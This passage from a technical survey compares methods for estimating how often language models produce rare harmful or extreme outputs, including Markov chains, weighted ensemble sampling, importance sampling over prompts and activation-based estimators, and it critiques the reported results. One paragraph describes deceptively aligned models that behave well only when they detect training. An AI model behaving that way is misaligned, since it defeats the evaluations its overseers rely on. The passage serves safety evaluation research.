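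They also compared the final histogram with one from the first half of each chain's steps at every tilt. In parts of the tails, the difference was nearly as large as the final estimate. They concluded that those estimates would probably change with more steps but were likely to have the right order of magnitude. That conclusion is somewhat generous, because a difference that large could mean the earlier estimate was almost zero. They recommend longer chains over more chains, since extra chains don't reduce the bias from stopping early. But longer chains take more time, because the steps in a chain can't run in parallel. At 50 tokens a second, one chain's 400,000 steps would take four to five days.

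In a smaller test with four other prompts, the tilted histograms reached further into every tail except the low-readability tail for one prompt, which probably needed different tilts.

### The claim of a 10⁸-fold improvement

The 10⁸-fold improvement over direct sampling claimed in the conference slides comes from estimating probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴ with about 10⁶ samples. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁴ draws to produce one such output on average, which is 10⁸ times as many. The conference summary by Dorman and colleagues gives 8 million generations for the same probability, which reduces the ratio to about 10⁷.

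Both ratios measure how small an estimate the method can return, but they don't compare the accuracy of the two methods. The 10⁻¹⁴ is the method's own estimate, so if it were a thousand times too low, the claimed improvement would be a thousand times too large. A fair comparison would set an acceptable error and measure how many draws and how much computing time each method needs to reach it, as Yang and colleagues did for altered weights.

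Such a comparison requires a reference probability. Direct sampling needs 100 hits for a 10% error, so with 4.2 million draws the event must have a probability of at least 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. That is roughly nine orders of magnitude above 10⁻¹⁴, and Yang and colleagues note that the deep tails remain unverified.

### How chains get stuck

Like the multilevel methods, the chains need a score that changes gradually as texts get closer to the event. If the score is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, a revision from one harmless answer to another leaves the score unchanged, so the chain accepts it however strong the tilt is. Until the first hit, the chain is no better at finding harmful answers than direct sampling. Dorman and colleagues therefore suggest tilting towards a graded stand-in, such as a count of words that suggest unsafe text. The weights then use the stand-in score, and the evaluator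 adds them up over the texts that the judge calls harmful. Even with a graded score, the chains in Yang and colleagues' test had no hits on events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. Yang and colleagues also caution that chains can pass the Gelman–Rubin check and still miss an event.

Strong tilts can also trap a chain. At β = 1, a chain whose score is at the cap of 15 accepts a revision that scores 3 with probability e⁻¹², or about once in 160,000 attempts. Dorman and colleagues saw chains get stuck in repetitive text this way. Early tokens are the hardest to change, because a cut before them makes the model rewrite nearly everything that made the score extreme.

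This matters most when there are separate kinds of rare output. Suppose extreme readability scores come either from repeated syllables or from very long sentences, and the first five tokens determine which. The chain cuts the text within those tokens in about 5% of steps. If one new ending in 10,000 scores high enough for the chain to accept it, the chain switches kinds about once in 200,000 steps, but it spends only 40,000 steps at each tilt. Each chain therefore tends to keep the kind it had when the tilt became strong. If only one chain in twenty ends up with long sentences, there is a 60% chance that none of ten chains will.

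The checks would not reveal the omission. The Gelman–Rubin statistic uses only scores, which can be similar across the surviving chains, and the bootstrap only resamples existing chains. The bootstrap does better if exactly one chain found the long sentences, because about 35% of the bootstrap sets would leave that chain out, which would widen the interval.

Dorman and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to rewrite the middle of a text with a model that can fill gaps, so that the beginning can change without losing the rest. The other is parallel tempering, which runs chains at several tilts at once and sometimes swaps their texts, so that a chain stuck at a strong tilt can receive a fresh text from a milder one.

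Importance sampling with known probabilities gives an estimate that averages exactly μ at any sample size, so a large overestimate is unlikely. These chains don't have that property, because a chain's early samples depend on where it started and MBAR also estimates its constants from the samples. Their estimate is only guaranteed to approach μ as the chains grow longer, so with chains of limited length it could be far too high as well as far too low.

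## Weighted ensemble sampling without steering

Weighted ensemble sampling draws every token from the unsteered target model, and its estimates average exactly μ at any sample size. Like SMC, it extends many partial outputs in parallel, copying some and dropping others. This shifts sampling towards partial outputs that look likely to end in the event. Liu and colleagues trace the method to Huber and Kim's 1996 simulations of proteins binding to each other, and believe they are the first to use it to estimate how often language models produce rare outputs.

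### Splitting and merging

The partial outputs are known as walkers. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with N walkers, each an empty text with weight 1/N.
2. Let the target model extend every walker to the next checkpoint, a fixed number of tokens away. The weights don't change.
3. Sort the walkers into bins, ideally so that those in the same bin have similar chances of ending in the event. The quantity that determines the bin is the reaction coordinate, a term from chemistry.
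4. Divide N places among the occupied bins. Liu and colleagues give each bin the same number.
5. Fill each bin's places by drawing from its own walkers with replacement, with chances proportional to their weights. If the bin has total weight W and n places, each copy gets weight W/n.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the texts are complete, then add up the weights of those in the event.

Ordinary resampling gives every surviving particle the same weight. Weighted ensemble sampling equalizes weights only within each bin, so an unlikely bin can hold many low-weight walkers.

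For example, suppose ten walkers are generating stories, each with weight 0.1. At the first checkpoint, nine stories are calm and one has started a quarrel. The calm stories go in one bin and the quarrel in another, and each bin gets five walkers. The quarrel story is split into five copies, each with weight 0.1/5 = 0.02, and the nine calm stories are reduced to five, each with weight 0.9/5 = 0.18. Half the computation now goes to continuing the quarrel, up from a tenth, but the quarrel's total weight is still 0.1.

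### Why the choice of bins can't bias the estimate

A walker of weight w has a chance w/W of filling each of its bin's n places, and every copy has weight W/n. The expected total weight of its copies is

n · (w/W) · (W/n) = w

The bin's weight and its number of places both cancel. The rest of the argument is the same as for SMC. Resampling and extending the walkers both preserve, on average, the sum of weight × g, where g is again the chance that a partial text ends in the event. The sum starts at μ and ends as the estimate, so the estimate equals μ on average.

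In the example, suppose g is 0.02 for the quarrel, 0.001 for one calm story and 0 for the other eight. Before resampling, the sum is 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0021. After resampling, the five quarrel copies contribute 5 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.002. Each of the five calm places has a 1/9 chance of going to the story with g = 0.001, so together they add 5 × 1/9 × 0.18 × 0.001 = 0.0001 on average, and the expected total is still 0.0021.

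If the program instead split the ten stories at random into two bins of five, the average would still be 0.0021. But each place in the quarrel's bin would have only a one in five chance of going to the quarrel, so the quarrel would disappear 33% of the time.

The bins may depend on anything the walkers have written so far, as long as every occupied bin keeps at least one place. Aristoff's *Analysis and optimization of weighted ensemble sampling* (2016) gives a more general proof that includes bins that adapt during the run. *Reducing Weighted Ensemble Variance With Optimal Trajectory Management* (2025) also notes that bins can change over time without causing bias, although it keeps them fixed for simplicity.

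### What makes a good set of bins

The bins do affect the variance, which Liu and colleagues write as

variance of μ̂ = Σ E[Σ wᵢ² Uᵢ] + Σ E[Σ (W_b²/n_b) V_b]

Here E is an average over runs. The first part covers every stretch of writing, and Uᵢ is the variance in g that the next stretch adds for walker i. The second part covers every resampling step, and V_b is the variance of g among the walkers in bin b. *Optimizing weighted ensemble sampling of steady states* (2018) calls the two parts mutation variance and selection variance. Its method sets the number of copies per bin to reduce mutation variance and defines the bins to reduce selection variance.

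If all the walkers in a bin have the same g, resampling adds no variance. *Weighted ensemble* (2022) similarly describes resampling as optimal when the members of a bin differ only in weight. In the example, resampling within the calm and quarrel bins adds a standard deviation of about 0.00013 to a sum of 0.0021. If the bins are random and the two stories with nonzero g land in different ones, resampling adds about 0.0018.

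Good bins can greatly reduce the sampling needed. Suppose one story in 100 has a quarrel in its opening, one in 100 of those turns toxic, and no calm story does, so that μ = 10⁻⁴. With one checkpoint after the opening and half the walkers in each bin, the relative variance per walker is 99 for starting a quarrel plus 2 × 99 for turning toxic, or 297, compared with 9,999 for direct sampling. A 10% error therefore takes about 30,000 walkers instead of a million draws.

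The method's advantage over direct sampling depends on the bins capturing most of the event. If calm stories also turned toxic once in 9,900, μ would double, calm stories would account for half of it, and the method would do no better than direct sampling. Poor bins do limited damage, however, because no weight can exceed about M/N when the program divides N places equally among M bins, whereas a badly steered proposal can produce weights in the billions.

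Extra bins help only if they separate walkers with different prospects. Liu and colleagues show that when places are split equally among bins, doubling the number of bins reduces a checkpoint's contribution to the variance only if a particular sum falls by more than half. Each bin adds to this sum its squared probability times the variance, within that bin, of g at the next checkpoint. If all walkers start in one bin, moving a random tenth of them into a second bin raises the contribution by 64%.

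As in SMC, resampling can only copy beginnings that some walker has already generated, so even ideal bins don't help if every harmful answer starts with an opening the model almost never generates. Weighted ensemble sampling works best when the path to the event consists of several moderately unlikely steps. More frequent checkpoints can split an unlikely phrase into such steps, but not a single unlikely token.

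### Activations first, then the judge's score

The ideal reaction coordinate is g. An approximation doesn't need to match g's values, as long as it puts walkers with similar chances of producing the target output in the same bin. The judge's score for the partial text can be a poor substitute early in generation, because it measures what the text already contains. Nearly every story looks harmless after four tokens, including those about to turn toxic.

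Early in an answer, the model's activations may be more informative than the score, because the model computes the next tokens from them. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that these activations help predict whether the finished answer will be safe. Once signs of the event appear in the text, the score measures progress towards it directly. Liu and colleagues therefore use activations for the first checkpoints and the score for the rest.

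Their most reliable version averages the last layer's activations over the tokens written so far, scales the result to length 1, compresses it to 32 numbers, and sorts the walkers into 12 clusters by similarity. After the switch, the program places bin boundaries at the median score, at the cutoffs for the top quarter, the top eighth and so on, and at some fixed scores, so that the highest scores are divided most finely. The clustering needs no training because it uses no examples of the event, but nothing ensures that the clusters differ in how often they lead to the event.

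To compare coordinates, Liu and colleagues used the hits among each walker's descendants to estimate how much each checkpoint contributed to the variance. At most checkpoints, the contribution was smaller with the combined coordinate than with the score alone. They acknowledge that this measure can miss a failure. Random bins had an estimated contribution of zero at every checkpoint because their runs produced almost no hits. The large-sample formula behind the measure is also only approximate here, because it assumes fixed bins and the clusters depend on the sample. The proof of unbiasedness doesn't require fixed bins.

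An evaluator without access to activations can use the score throughout. The evaluator then needs only an interface that continues partial answers, as with Dorman and colleagues' chains.

### The test on toxic stories

Liu and colleagues compared weighted ensemble sampling with Zhao and colleagues' twisted SMC and Angell and colleagues' activation steering. In the first test, TinyStories-33M generated 20-token stories and a toxicity classifier scored them. Each method was allowed 14,336 outputs per run. Weighted ensemble sampling used all of them for the estimate, while the other two used 10,240 for training and 4,096 for the estimate.

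The table shows results for a prompt about a girl who finds a strange cabinet. The reference probability is 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The last column is direct sampling's variance at 14,336 draws divided by each method's variance. The values for direct sampling and the gains for the two steered methods are calculated here from the reported figures.

| Method | Mean estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation across runs (× 10⁻⁵) | Runs with no hits | Gain |
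|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% | 1 |
| Twisted SMC | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% | 0.47 |
| Activation steering | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% | 0.63 |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, random bins | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16 |

Liu and colleagues rank the methods mainly by how far each mean estimate is from the reference. The error is 4.2% for the last row, 10.5% for twisted SMC and 34.7% for activation steering. But the reference comes from 1,048,576 direct draws with about 13 hits, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. Every mean in the table except the one for random bins lies inside that interval. The means are also noisy, with standard errors over the stated 40 runs of about 0.7 × 10⁻⁵ for twisted SMC and 0.3 × 10⁻⁵ for the last row.

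The choice of coordinate is another difficulty because Liu and colleagues describe 16 internal signals and three options for switching to the score, and they selected versions after seeing the results. With so many noisy means, some will be close to the reference by luck. One other version had an error of only 1.0%, with a gain of 2.02.

The spread across runs is stronger evidence, and it shows a modest gain. The best version needs about half as many outputs as direct sampling for the same variance, but its standard deviation still exceeds its mean. Its clearest advantage is that nearly every run produces some hits. Part of the remaining spread may come from calm stories that turn toxic at the end. If a bin has half the total weight and a twelfth of the walkers, each walker in it has a weight of about 4.2 × 10⁻⁴, so a single hit among them gives an estimate 34 times the reference.

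The comparison with activation steering also depends on whether the evaluator counts training toward the budget. If training is excluded, the fair comparison for the two steered methods is 4,096 direct draws, and their gains rise to 1.6 for twisted SMC and 2.2 for activation steering, which matches the best weighted ensemble result. Counting all the training toward one estimate is reasonable for an evaluator who needs only one, but Angell and colleagues designed their search to serve hundreds of requests.

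Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. With 40 runs, the share of runs without hits must be a multiple of 2.5%, but the four shares reported for weighted ensemble sampling fit 34 runs instead. The effective sample size reported for the random bins is 4,085 from about 14 hits, but it can't exceed the number of hits.

On the other three prompts, the selected versions with activations also had gains above 1. Using the score alone gave gains below 1 on two of the four prompts, and random bins gave gains of 0.15 to 0.33. These results are stronger evidence for the choice of coordinate than for the ranking against the steered methods.

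### The test on harmful requests

The second test used requests from StrongREJECT, answers of 256 tokens and five runs per method. The budget was 1,024 outputs, of which the two steered methods used 768 for training. The table gives the mean estimates for three requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with their errors relative to 10,000 direct draws. The last column gives the expected standard error of the average of five direct runs of 1,024 draws each.

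| Type of request | Reference | Twisted SMC | Activation steering | Weighted ensemble | Direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 0.0259 | 0.0118 (54%) | 0.0179 (31%) | 0.0223 (14%) | 9% |
| Hate or harassment | 0.0379 | 0.0079 (79%) | 0.0213 (44%) | 0.0319 (16%) | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.0025 | 0 (100%) | 0.0057 (129%) | 0.0031 (26%) | 28% |

Weighted ensemble sampling was the most accurate of the three methods tested, but these events are common enough to count by direct sampling. For the disinformation request, a single run of 1,024 direct draws produces about 27 equally weighted hits, with a relative error of about 19%. The weighted ensemble runs averaged about 30 hits, with an effective sample size of 5.9. Effective sample size is a rough guide to precision, but here it doesn't suggest an advantage over direct sampling.

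The steered baselines also barely steered the model. For the disinformation request, activation steering produced harmful outputs in 6 of 256 draws (2.34%), compared with 2.59% of direct draws. The six hits had an effective sample size of 5.92, so their weights were almost equal, as happens when the proposal is nearly the same as the target model. The baseline was therefore little more than 256 direct draws. In the story test, by contrast, activation steering raised the hit rate to 45%.

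The search for settings may explain the difference. A hit from a strongly steered answer of 256 tokens can have a tiny weight, while one from a nearly unsteered answer has a weight near 1. With only 768 training draws, a few nearly unsteered hits could dominate the search and push it toward weak steering. Angell and colleagues pooled answers from about 31 requests for their search, whereas Liu and colleagues ran the published code with its default settings on a smaller budget. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well-tuned activation steering would compare.

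The budget also does not count calls to the judge. With a checkpoint every 16 tokens and a switch after token 96, the program scores each walker at nine later checkpoints and again at the end, while direct sampling scores each answer once. Liu and colleagues report that their method took less time than the two steered methods, which had to train a proposal first.

### Reusing outputs after the event changes

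A safety team may revise its definition of harm after a run has finished. Because the walkers' weights don't depend on that definition, the team can apply a new one to the stored outputs and add up the weights of those that meet it. The estimate remains unbiased for any definition chosen without looking at those outputs. If the team adds a category because an example turned up in the sample, the estimate will tend to be too high.

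Liu and colleagues tested this on the TinyStories prompt about a rhinoceros. They ran each method for stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, then lowered the threshold without generating anything new. The weighted ensemble column shows the version that switches from activations to the score at token 8. All values are × 10⁻⁵:

| Threshold | Reference | Twisted SMC | Activation steering | Weighted ensemble |
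|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (original) | 4.39 | 4.72 | 4.53 | 4.23 |
| 4.5 | 6.58 | 5.53 | 5.25 | 6.77 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 7.65 | 7.79 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 28.9 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 28.5 |

At the lowest threshold, the steered estimates were 61% and 58% too low, while the weighted ensemble estimate was within 2% of the reference. That reference is based on about 300 hits, so this comparison is much stronger evidence than the small differences at the original threshold.

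Liu and colleagues explain the shortfall by proving that samples from the ideal proposal can't give an unbiased estimate for an enlarged event, because that proposal never produces the newly added outputs. The proposals in the test were not ideal in this sense, since steered models and positive twists normally keep full support. Their reused estimates are therefore still unbiased, but most runs come out too low because the added outputs rarely appear.

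A second result covers this case. If ρ is the newly added share of the enlarged event's probability, and η is the proposal's chance of producing an added output, then

relative variance of μ̂ ≥ (1/N) · (ρ²/η − 1)

When the threshold falls from 5 to 3, ρ is about 0.85. Reaching a 10% error with 4,096 draws then requires at least 1.7% of the proposal's outputs to score between 3 and 5. An evaluator can check that share in the stored sample before reusing the sample, and train a new proposal if the share is too small. Dorman and colleagues' pooled chains should be less vulnerable because the pool includes mild tilts and an untilted run, although Liu and colleagues group them with the steered methods.

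Lowering a threshold is also an easy change for weighted ensemble sampling, because the score bins already spread walkers across the range just below the original threshold. The bins would not help with a new category of harm unrelated to the old score. The reused estimate would still be unbiased, but the walkers most likely to produce the new kind of output might be among the few high-weight walkers in the low-score bins, so the variance could exceed that of direct sampling.

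## Rare outputs over randomly drawn prompts

Most of the methods above hold the prompt fixed. If the prompt is random instead, and the model always takes its most likely token, the event probability becomes

μ = Σ p(x), summed over every prompt x that leads to the event

where p(x) is the chance of drawing prompt x. The evaluator now biases the prompts and leaves the model alone, so the importance weights are ratios of prompt probabilities.

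Wu and Hilton started this line of work in 2024 by estimating the probability μ of a deliberately simple event, that a given token is the model's top choice for the next token after a random prompt. They used language models of one, two and four layers and eight prompt distributions, such as hexadecimal digits, Python code ending in a colon, and unconnected English words. Each position in a prompt is drawn independently, so the prompts are mostly nonsense, but the probability p(x) of a prompt x is easy to compute. For each distribution they picked 256 tokens with μ between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and measured μ with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts. Each estimation method could use about as much compute as 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. In that many random prompts, a token with μ = 10⁻⁵ would be the top choice 0.66 times on average, and a token with μ = 10⁻⁹ would be the top choice 0.00007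 times.

### Searching for prompts

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the token probabilities at each position separately:

qᵢ(u) = pᵢ(u) · e^(sᵢ(u)/T), rescaled to sum to one

The score sᵢ(u) estimates how much the target token's logit would rise, on average, if token u were at position i. One gradient calculation gives this estimate for every possible u. The temperature T sets how strongly the scores bias the draw. Because the positions stay independent, the weight is exactly the product of the ratios pᵢ/qᵢ.

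Scoring each position separately works badly when tokens matter only in combination. Suppose the last two words of a prompt each come from a list of 100, and the model produces the target token only when they match. Averaged over the other position, every word scores the same, so only 1% of ITGIS's samples match. If ITGIS happens to favour a particular word in one position, it may start to favour the matching word in the other, and it then finds that pair but undersamples the other 99.

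Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole prompt instead. With M(x) for the target token's logit on prompt x, it samples from

q(x) = p(x) · e^(M(x)/T) / Z

This is the tilted distribution from the Markov chain section, applied to prompts instead of outputs. The chain picks a random position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token that should raise the logit, and accepts or rejects the new prompt. The weight is Z · e^(−M(x)/T). The constant Z is unknown and must be estimated from samples, so the final estimate is no longer exactly unbiased.

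Each proposal needs a forward and a backward pass through the model. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues add a gradient-based test that takes little compute and discards poor proposals before the model runs on them. This cut the runtime by 16.4% on the one-layer model, with similar accuracy. The speedup is less useful on GPT-2, where both the original and the faster version were far from the reference values, probably because the chains rarely reached the event.

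### Extrapolating from activations

Both samplers have to find a prompt that triggers the event. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, describes a case where any search would fail. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but that hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

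Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) applies the same idea to activations. For each of n random prompts, it records the activation just before the model computes its logits. It rescales these activations so that different directions are uncorrelated, then splits each into a part a, along a direction that favours the target token, and a remainder b. Pairing every a with every b gives n² synthetic activations, and the estimate is the fraction that would give the target token the highest logit. With n = 65,536 there are about 4.3 billion pairs, so the method can return estimates near 10⁻⁹ without finding a prompt that triggers the target token.

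The pairing assumes that a and b are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Suppose the target token requires extreme values of both, and each is extreme in one prompt in 10,000. Independence gives μ = 10⁻⁸, but the true value can range from zero, if the two extremes never occur in the same prompt, to 10⁻⁴, if they always occur together.

Wu and Hilton also included a simple baseline, Gaussian Logit Difference, which fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit.

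### Scoring estimates that span orders of magnitude

Comparing these methods takes a loss that treats a tenfold error at 10⁻⁹ like a tenfold error at 10⁻⁵. Squared error doesn't, since the commonest tokens dominate it. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true value to the estimate:

loss = μ/μ̂ − ln(μ/μ̂) − 1

The loss is zero when the estimate is exact, and it grows much faster for underestimates than for overestimates. It is also a proper scoring rule: someone unsure of μ does best by reporting the average of its possible values, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone who thinks μ is equally likely to be 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁵ should report about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Under squared error on the logarithm, the best report would be 10⁻⁷.

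The two samplers often return an estimate of exactly zero, which makes μ/μ̂ infinite, and a single zero makes the average loss infinite too. (The quantile log error in the altered-weights section stays finite with a few zeros because it is a percentile.) Wu and Hilton avoided this problem by passing each method's estimates x through a fitted curve, a·xᶜ + b, before scoring them. Both importance samplers then beat QLD, and QLD beat the Gaussian baseline, which was barely better than the best constant guess. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, where combinations of tokens probably matter more.

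The fitted curve makes this ranking hard to interpret, because choosing a, b and c requires the true probabilities. The curve also hides consistent bias, since a method whose estimates were always 50 times too high would get a perfect score with a = 1/50.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July 2026, Parulekar and Liu replace the curve with a loss that stays finite at zero, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss:

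loss = μ^(α−2) · ∫ (t − μ) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from μ to μ̂

The small constant ε prevents the integral from blowing up at zero, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. At α = 2 with ε = 0, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss, and at α = 1.5 the two directions cost the same. An optional further factor, μ^(−γ), gives extra weight to the rarest events. Ignoring ε, the losses are:

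| Error | Too high, α = 2 | Too low, α = 2 | Either direction, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.4 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 100-fold | 3.6 | 94 | 16 |
| 1,000-fold | 5.9 | 992 | 59 |

The loss for an estimate of zero is now finite, but it depends on ε. With the ε that Parulekar and Liu use at α = 1.5, that loss is about 30 when μ is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 when μ is 10⁻⁵. They found that the losses of the two samplers fell steeply as ε grew, although the comparison between the leading methods hardly changed.

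With the factor μ^(α−2), an exact estimate still gets the lowest loss, but someone who is unsure may no longer do best by reporting the average. In the example with 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, the best report at α = 1.5 is 10⁻⁷. Over a billion prompts, that corresponds to 100 failures, while the expected number is about 5,000. An evaluator who cares about the expected number of failures should prefer α = 2, where the factor equals 1.

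### Multilevel splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu also propose the estimator GA-AMLS (Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting), which applies the multilevel splitting described in the section on twisted SMC to activations instead of texts. It first runs the model on 65,536 random prompts, records the final activations, and fits a probability distribution to them. Splitting starts from 2,000 of these activations. Each activation's score is its margin, the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, and the event is a margin of at least zero. Each level keeps the top 40% of activations and revises copies of them in 900 small random steps that follow the fitted distribution.

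Estimating the probability of an event that occurs with probability 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels. The margin rises smoothly towards the event, as multilevel methods require, and activations, unlike tokens, can be changed by small amounts.

They tested it on Wu and Hilton's models and prompt distributions, without the fitted curve. The table shows average losses over the eight distributions:

| Model | α | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
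|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 1.5 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers | 1.5 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | 1.5 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer | 2 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 2 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalised equally, GA-AMLS has the lowest loss, though only narrowly on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalised more, QLD has by far the lowest loss, because its estimates are mostly too high, which α = 2 barely penalises. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but its estimates are sometimes far too low. Most of the resulting loss comes from one prompt distribution, the hexadecimal digits. On the two-layer model, this distribution contributes about 19,000 of GA-AMLS's loss of 20,500 at α = 2. Without it, the near-tie at α = 1.5 becomes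 a loss of 19 for GA-AMLS against 52 for QLD.

The importance samplers came first in Wu and Hilton's comparison but now come last, for two reasons. Without the fitted curve, their estimates of zero are no longer hidden. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public QLD code, which improved QLD's results.

QLD's win at α = 2 doesn't mean it measures the tail better. An evaluator who fears underestimates could instead multiply another method's estimates by a safety factor. They could easily remove a constant bias by measuring it on tokens common enough to count directly, but QLD overestimates more as events get rarer, so a correction based on common tokens would be too small.

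The reference values are noisy for the rarest tokens, which makes the comparison less certain. At μ = 10⁻⁹, 2³² random prompts give about four hits, so the reference value has a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu excluded tokens with fewer than 20 hits, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model at α = 1.5. Its advantage was clearest for rare tokens with 50 to 200 hits.

GA-AMLS is also slow. On the two-layer model, one estimate took 408 seconds, compared with 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and 1.3 for QLD. Each of these runs estimates the probability of a single token, whereas one batch of direct draws counts every token in the vocabulary at once. GA-AMLS is therefore most useful when an evaluator cares about a few very rare tokens.

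### The bias of a fitted distribution

Under ideal conditions, multilevel splitting gives an unbiased estimate of an event's probability under the distribution it samples from. GA-AMLS samples from the fitted distribution, which may differ from μ, so even a perfect run returns the event's probability under the fit.

The 65,536 recorded activations provide little information about values that occur once in a billion prompts, so estimates of their probability depend mainly on the tail shape assumed in the fit. For a single coordinate, a normal distribution gives a value above 6 a probability of about 10⁻⁹. The Student-t distribution that Parulekar and Liu chose, which has heavier tails, gives it about 10⁻³. They tried several tail shapes on 12 tokens with hexadecimal prompts. With a normal distribution, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with 8% for their default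 and none for a still heavier tail. The choice made much less difference on the two other prompt distributions they tried.

Repeating the run doesn't reveal the problem. For a given token, the standard deviation of the estimates across five runs was typically at most 0.10 on a log₁₀ scale, while the errors varied between tokens by 0.7 to 3.1. Error bars from repeated runs would therefore be far too narrow. The method may also visit activations that no prompt can produce, and so count failures that can never happen.

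### Severity levels for black-box models

GA-AMLS needs the model's internals and covers only single tokens. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies levels to whole responses from models that can only be queried. Its method, RARETRAP, first builds a distribution over prompts. It draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution, and a fixed random map turns them into 40 points in the token-embedding space of a second model, the surrogate. The surrogate represents each token as a list of numbers, which is a point in this space. The prompt consists of the token nearest to each of the 40 points, and these tokens need not form a sentence.

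Response severity defines the levels. The method sends 1,000 prompts, and each level keeps the 100 most severe cases and revises their underlying numbers, so every completed level contributes a factor of 0.1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, with response length as the severity, the thresholds rose from 492 tokens to 1,022, then 2,243, then the target of 6,000. In the last set, 23.3% of responses exceeded the target, so the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.233 = 2.33 × 10⁻⁴, using 3,700 queries.

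Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models for two failures, responses of at least 20,000 tokens and extreme repetition. They tested two commercial models for length only. The estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was 0.013 for GPT-5.4 and 3.35 × 10⁻⁴ for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort. The open-weight models always chose the most likely next token, but the commercial models used their providers' default sampling, so the commercial estimates average over random outputs as well as random prompts.

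In four configurations, the average of five runs fell inside the 95% interval from direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only in that range, not for much smaller probabilities. Most of the events were also fairly common, and in 16 of the 40 open-weight tests the first 200 prompts were enough. If the draws at each level were independent, the GPT-5.4 estimate would be at most about 2.5 times as efficient as direct sampling, and the Sonnet estimate at 6,000 tokens at most nearly 40 times as efficient. Correlation between related prompts makes the real gains smaller.

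### When the prompt distribution is a choice

The probabilities depend heavily on the surrogate. These are some of the estimates for responses of at least 20,000 tokens:

| Model | Its own embeddings as surrogate | Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.545 | 0.0093 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.305 | 0.018 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.019 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 |

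Response length also depends on the map from random numbers to tokens. When Eshra and colleagues used Nemotron-Nano-9B's own embeddings as the surrogate, its median response reached the limit of 20,003 tokens. When they switched to a map that ignored the layout of the embeddings, the median fell to 592.

Each prompt distribution defines a different μ, so these differences aren't errors in estimating a single failure rate. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their figures as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the failures occur in deployment. Models can be compared on a shared distribution, as in the last column, but the comparison holds only for that kind of prompt. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the reference prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that these prompts are very unlike ordinary traffic.

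A result for one distribution can still limit the failure rate under another. If no prompt is more than c times as likely in deployment as in the test, then

deployment rate ≤ c · μ

The Alignment Research Center proposes a use of this kind for deceptively aligned models, which behave well only when they detect that they are in training and so might pass every ordinary test. An evaluator could instead design a prompt distribution wide enough to give some probability to anything the model might meet in deployment, and estimate the failure rate μ under that distribution. Such a wide distribution gives each prompt little probability, so c is large. If c is a million, showing that the deployment failure rate is below one in 1,000 requires showing that μ is below 10⁻⁹. An estimate of μ that is 100 times too low weakens the guarantee by a factor of 100.

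Mixing in real prompts keeps c small for the traffic they represent. If half the test prompts come from the deployment distribution and half from a wider one, c is at most 2. The evaluator then needs a description of real traffic that a program can sample from. Wu and Hilton's independent tokens and RARETRAP's random maps were designed to avoid this requirement.

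## When the corrections fail

Most of the methods above are proven to give estimates that are right on average or that approach the truth with enough sampling. A single run can still be wrong by orders of magnitude, usually on the low side, and its weights often show no obvious problem. Some failures occur because the proposal may rarely or never produce part of the event. A faulty judge or mismatched software can also make the estimate wrong, even when the proposal is perfect.

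### Truncated sampling and missing support

As the first section noted, truncated sampling can break the support condition. At each step, top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods give every other token a probability of zero.

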